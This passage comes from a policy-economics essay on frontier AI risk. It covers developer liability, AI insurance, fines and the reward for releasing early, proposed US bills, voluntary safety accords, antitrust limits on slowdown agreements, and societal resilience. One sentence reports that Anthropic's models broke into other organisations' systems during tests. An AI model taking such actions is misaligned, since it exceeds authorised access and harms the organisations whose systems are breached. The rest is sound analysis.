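| Average damage prevented per year | $60 million | $6 billion |
| Most the developer would pay for the safeguard | $60 million | $840 million |

If the safeguard against the ordinary accident costs $40 million a year, full liability makes it worth buying. But if victims can prove their case only half the time, the safeguard saves the developer an average of only $30 million a year in damages, so the developer won't buy it. People suing over harm from chatbots have this difficulty proving their cases. Courts can compensate by awarding punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss), or legislators can make cases easier to prove.

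In the catastrophe, shareholders can lose no more than the company's value of $1.4 trillion, so they would pay at most $840 million for a safeguard worth $6 billion to the public. If the company were worth $100 billion, they would pay at most $60 million. Rising valuations have therefore given developers much more reason to fear a catastrophe, though still not nearly enough. Victims would collect far less than $1.4 trillion, since most of a developer's value lies in future sales that a catastrophe would probably destroy.

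Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Suppose a certain kind of failure usually does $100 million of damage, but one time in 100 it does $1 trillion, of which the developer could pay only $100 billion. A court could spread the unpayable $900 billion over the 99 milder cases, adding about $9.1 billion to the damages in each. The developer would then have reason to prevent the whole class of failures.

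One difficulty is that a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The award would also be 91 times the victim's actual loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional. Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous models, which would not depend on a court setting the right award after a near miss.

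A revised EU liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. It covers injuries to individuals and damage to their property, but not most losses suffered by businesses. Some developers object that broad liability would discourage them from releasing models for free, because they can't control what people do with a downloaded copy. Having fewer free models would be a real loss, but if developers don't pay for the damage, the victims do, and they had even less control over how the model was used.

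### Why insurance covers only part of the danger

Insurance can turn a possible future loss into a bill that managers must pay this year. An insurer covering the $1 billion accident would charge at least $100 million a year if the risk were 10%, and at least $40 million if it were 4%. A developer that bought the $40 million safeguard would immediately cut its premium by $60 million, provided the insurer could tell that the safeguard worked.

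Insurers have helped reduce other risks. In the 1890s, American fire insurers paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests electrical products. But Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers often do little to reduce risk, because they can't measure which precautions work or would lose customers by insisting on them. AI models change every few months, so insurers have few past claims to base prices on.

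Many insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a business's general liability policy no longer pays for injuries or damage caused by generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them.

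Other insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. These policies mostly cover harm to customers, and developers already have some commercial reason to prevent that harm.

The largest risks remain mostly uninsured. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source thought the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster. Hurricane Katrina, one of the most expensive disasters insurers have ever faced, cost them roughly $100 billion in today's money. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident may exceed the capacity of any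 single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate".

The US dealt with a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power. Each plant carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up a body to inspect its members' plants, and its ratings affect what members pay for some of their insurance.

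AI developers could create an insurance pool like the nuclear industry's, which would give them a financial reason to watch one another. The main drawback is that a careless member could pass part of its losses on to careful ones, so inspections would have to be strict. The law also caps what nuclear companies pay, and a similar cap for AI would leave the public to bear the losses in the worst cases, as it does now.

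### What rules do to the reward for releasing early

A developer that breaks a safety rule in order to launch sooner gains on average if

*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is the profit from launching sooner, *p* is the chance of a fine and *F* is its size. In the earlier example, delaying a model by one month cost a developer of Anthropic's size $1.32 billion in sales, nearly all of it profit. The table compares that with the largest fines available under two existing laws.

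| Law | Largest fine | Share of $1.32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.08% |
| EU, fine imposed in 2026 | About $138 million | 10% |
| EU, fine imposed in 2027 | About $1.5 billion | 114% |

California's law has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because Anthropic's revenue grew about elevenfold in a year, a fine based on 2025 revenue would be far too small to outweigh a month's sales. A fine imposed in 2027 could be large enough to do so, but only if the developer thought it had at least an 88% chance of paying the maximum. The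 Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which might cost a developer more than the fine.

If developers needed a regulator's approval before selling a model, as drug makers do for new drugs, they would gain nothing by skipping tests. The US has so far relied on developers' consent. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models and gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

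*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | What it adds | Effect on the payoff from releasing early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | A rushed model may be blocked, but only if evaluators find the danger |
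| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Nobody can win customers by skipping the review |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Cutting tests is harder to hide and costs more if harm follows |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that its practice has become stricter than the June order. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led the first version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. It combined audits and incident reports with uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a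 Democrat who cosponsored that version, introduced the revised one. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

Congress may not pass any of them soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which is as long as the whole race lasts in Gan's scenario.

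Requiring approval before sale also leaves developers with a reason to move quickly, because the first to finish training can apply first. Nor would it prevent harm that happens before release. Anthropic's models, for example, have broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act addresses the speed of development directly, through a possible limit on capability growth.

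In the AI Futures Project's worked example, which supplied Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe, strict regulation lowers that chance to about 40%. Outside assessors estimate the risk from each company, and the government caps it. Both numbers are judgments, so the example illustrates what supporters hope for and is not evidence that regulation would work this well.

### The case against regulation

Some people expect regulation to do more harm than competition would. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that established companies support new rules because these would protect them from start-ups and open-weight models. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from 2026 that government intervention might mainly protect existing developers' profits.

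The worry that regulation could keep new developers out is reasonable. If complying with a rule cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its annualised revenue, while a developer with sales of $100 million would pay 20%. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers or asking less of them. California's strictest requirements apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the first FRONTIER Act had tiers based on size. But an exemption is risky if a small company can train a dangerous model.

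Higher barriers to entry might also make AI safer, because in several of the race models fewer competitors mean less danger. But customers would probably pay more and have less choice. So people who favour competition and people who fear a race can agree about what a rule would do and still disagree about whether to pass it.

Drug regulation provides some evidence about the harm caution can do. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied the 1962 law that required American drug companies to prove their products worked. The number of new drugs per year fell by more than half, and he estimated that patients lost more from missing and late drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists have questioned how much of the fall the law caused. An AI regulator could also be too cautious, because the public would blame it for a disaster it had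 allowed but might never hear about a medical discovery it had delayed.

Peltzman's comparison is less persuasive for catastrophic harm. A bad drug injures the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. If a regulator approves a model that then causes an irreversible disaster, nobody can correct the decision. Each month of earlier release would have to bring very large benefits to justify even a small added chance of such a disaster. The same argument favours letting companies release an office assistant without waiting for approval if it cannot do much damage.

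The other common objection is that if American developers have to wait for approval, customers might switch to Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. A sales rule can cover foreign companies too, as the EU's does, so a Chinese developer would need the same approval to sell to American businesses. It is much harder to stop people from downloading a model or to influence what a foreign government builds for itself, and doing so would require an agreement between countries.

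### Agreements to slow down

Developers have shown some interest in slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support after Dario Amodei called for it in September 2026. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. The letter did not commit any company to slow down. A public campaign called Team Human goes further and demands an international agreement to slow AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

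On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI). The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as keeping the US on a path of self-regulation. Basu reports that the accord mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start".

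The companies have since agreed to dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each has promised that by the end of December 2026 it will hire an outside auditor, set up its own safety monitoring team and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards. By the end of January 2027, each should have basic internal standards for those safeguards, and hopes that a committee of independent directors will have met to check whether it is keeping its promises.

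These commitments are still voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for auditors to finish. Hiring an auditor by December may therefore not affect a model released in January.

The results will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally hired its own pollution auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and their plants polluted less. AI companies that hire their own auditors are closer to the old system, so a common fund and random assignment would be a cheap improvement to the accord.

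Even honest audits would not slow development. In Gan's model, the accord does not change what each developer gains by speeding up, although its audits can reduce danger by improving safety work. A voluntary agreement could do more in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies facing moderate levels of danger may race only because each expects the other to. A credible public promise about speed could then be enough to change their behavior, but the accord doesn't contain one.

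#### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If two developers agree to hold back their new models for three months, customers must keep using older ones, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel limiting supply. The companies could also use their meetings to discuss prices.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court would not consider whether competition itself was harmful. Encouragement from the White House wouldn't necessarily protect developers either, because the court held in 1940 that informal approval by officials does not excuse a price-fixing scheme.

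Competition authorities have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between AI developers. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI developers could likewise use a safety agreement to avoid safeguards that one of them might otherwise have introduced.

Sharing test methods and reports of dangerous failures carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on release dates or development speed, because each company remains free to decide what to sell and when. Companies that want such an agreement could ask the Justice Department whether it would object, though its answer wouldn't stop customers from suing. Congress could also exempt the agreement from antitrust law and have officials supervise it. A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid the antitrust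 problem, since the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

#### Checking that others have slowed down

An agreement to slow down works only if companies can detect cheating, which is difficult because a developer can improve a model for months before releasing it. Training a leading model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can measure both. But developers use the same chips to serve customers and to do capability and safety research, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

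Inspections might have to be very precise to enforce Gan's common rule, which allows each developer to put only 0.06% of its computing into capability research, compared with 50% in the race. A company that secretly used 1% would be using about 17 times its allowance, and in Gan's model its capabilities would advance about four times as fast. Inspectors could easily miss 1% of a data centre's work. A less strict rule would be easier to check. So would a ban on training runs above a certain size, although researchers may find ways to get the same capabilities from less computing.

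Evaluators with an employee's access could compare computing records with what staff were working on. Protected channels for whistleblowers would also help. For checks between countries, each government would also have to let foreign inspectors into sites it considers important to national security, or trust equipment that reports on its chips without revealing the work done on them.

### Reducing the damage when prevention fails

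Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means that society can withstand and recover from harm, whichever developer's model was involved. For example, companies can fix software flaws faster, hospitals can prepare to work without their computers, and laboratories can check who is ordering dangerous genetic material. These measures help against foreign and downloaded models, which an American licence or a company's promise may not cover.

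Better preparation for accidents does not make developers more careful, and it might make them less so, because a developer has less to lose from causing an accident that society can cope with. This effect disappears when the damage far exceeds the company's value. Suppose a disaster would cost the public $10 trillion and better preparation halves that to $5 trillion. A developer worth $1.4 trillion would lose everything in either case, so its incentive would not change. The public would lose half as much, though preparation would not help in a disaster that nobody survives.

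Someone also has to pay for resilience. A hospital has its own reasons to keep its patients safe during a cyberattack, but a system that detects new diseases benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. Governments would probably have to pay for much of this shared protection, possibly with a tax on the developers whose models increase the danger.
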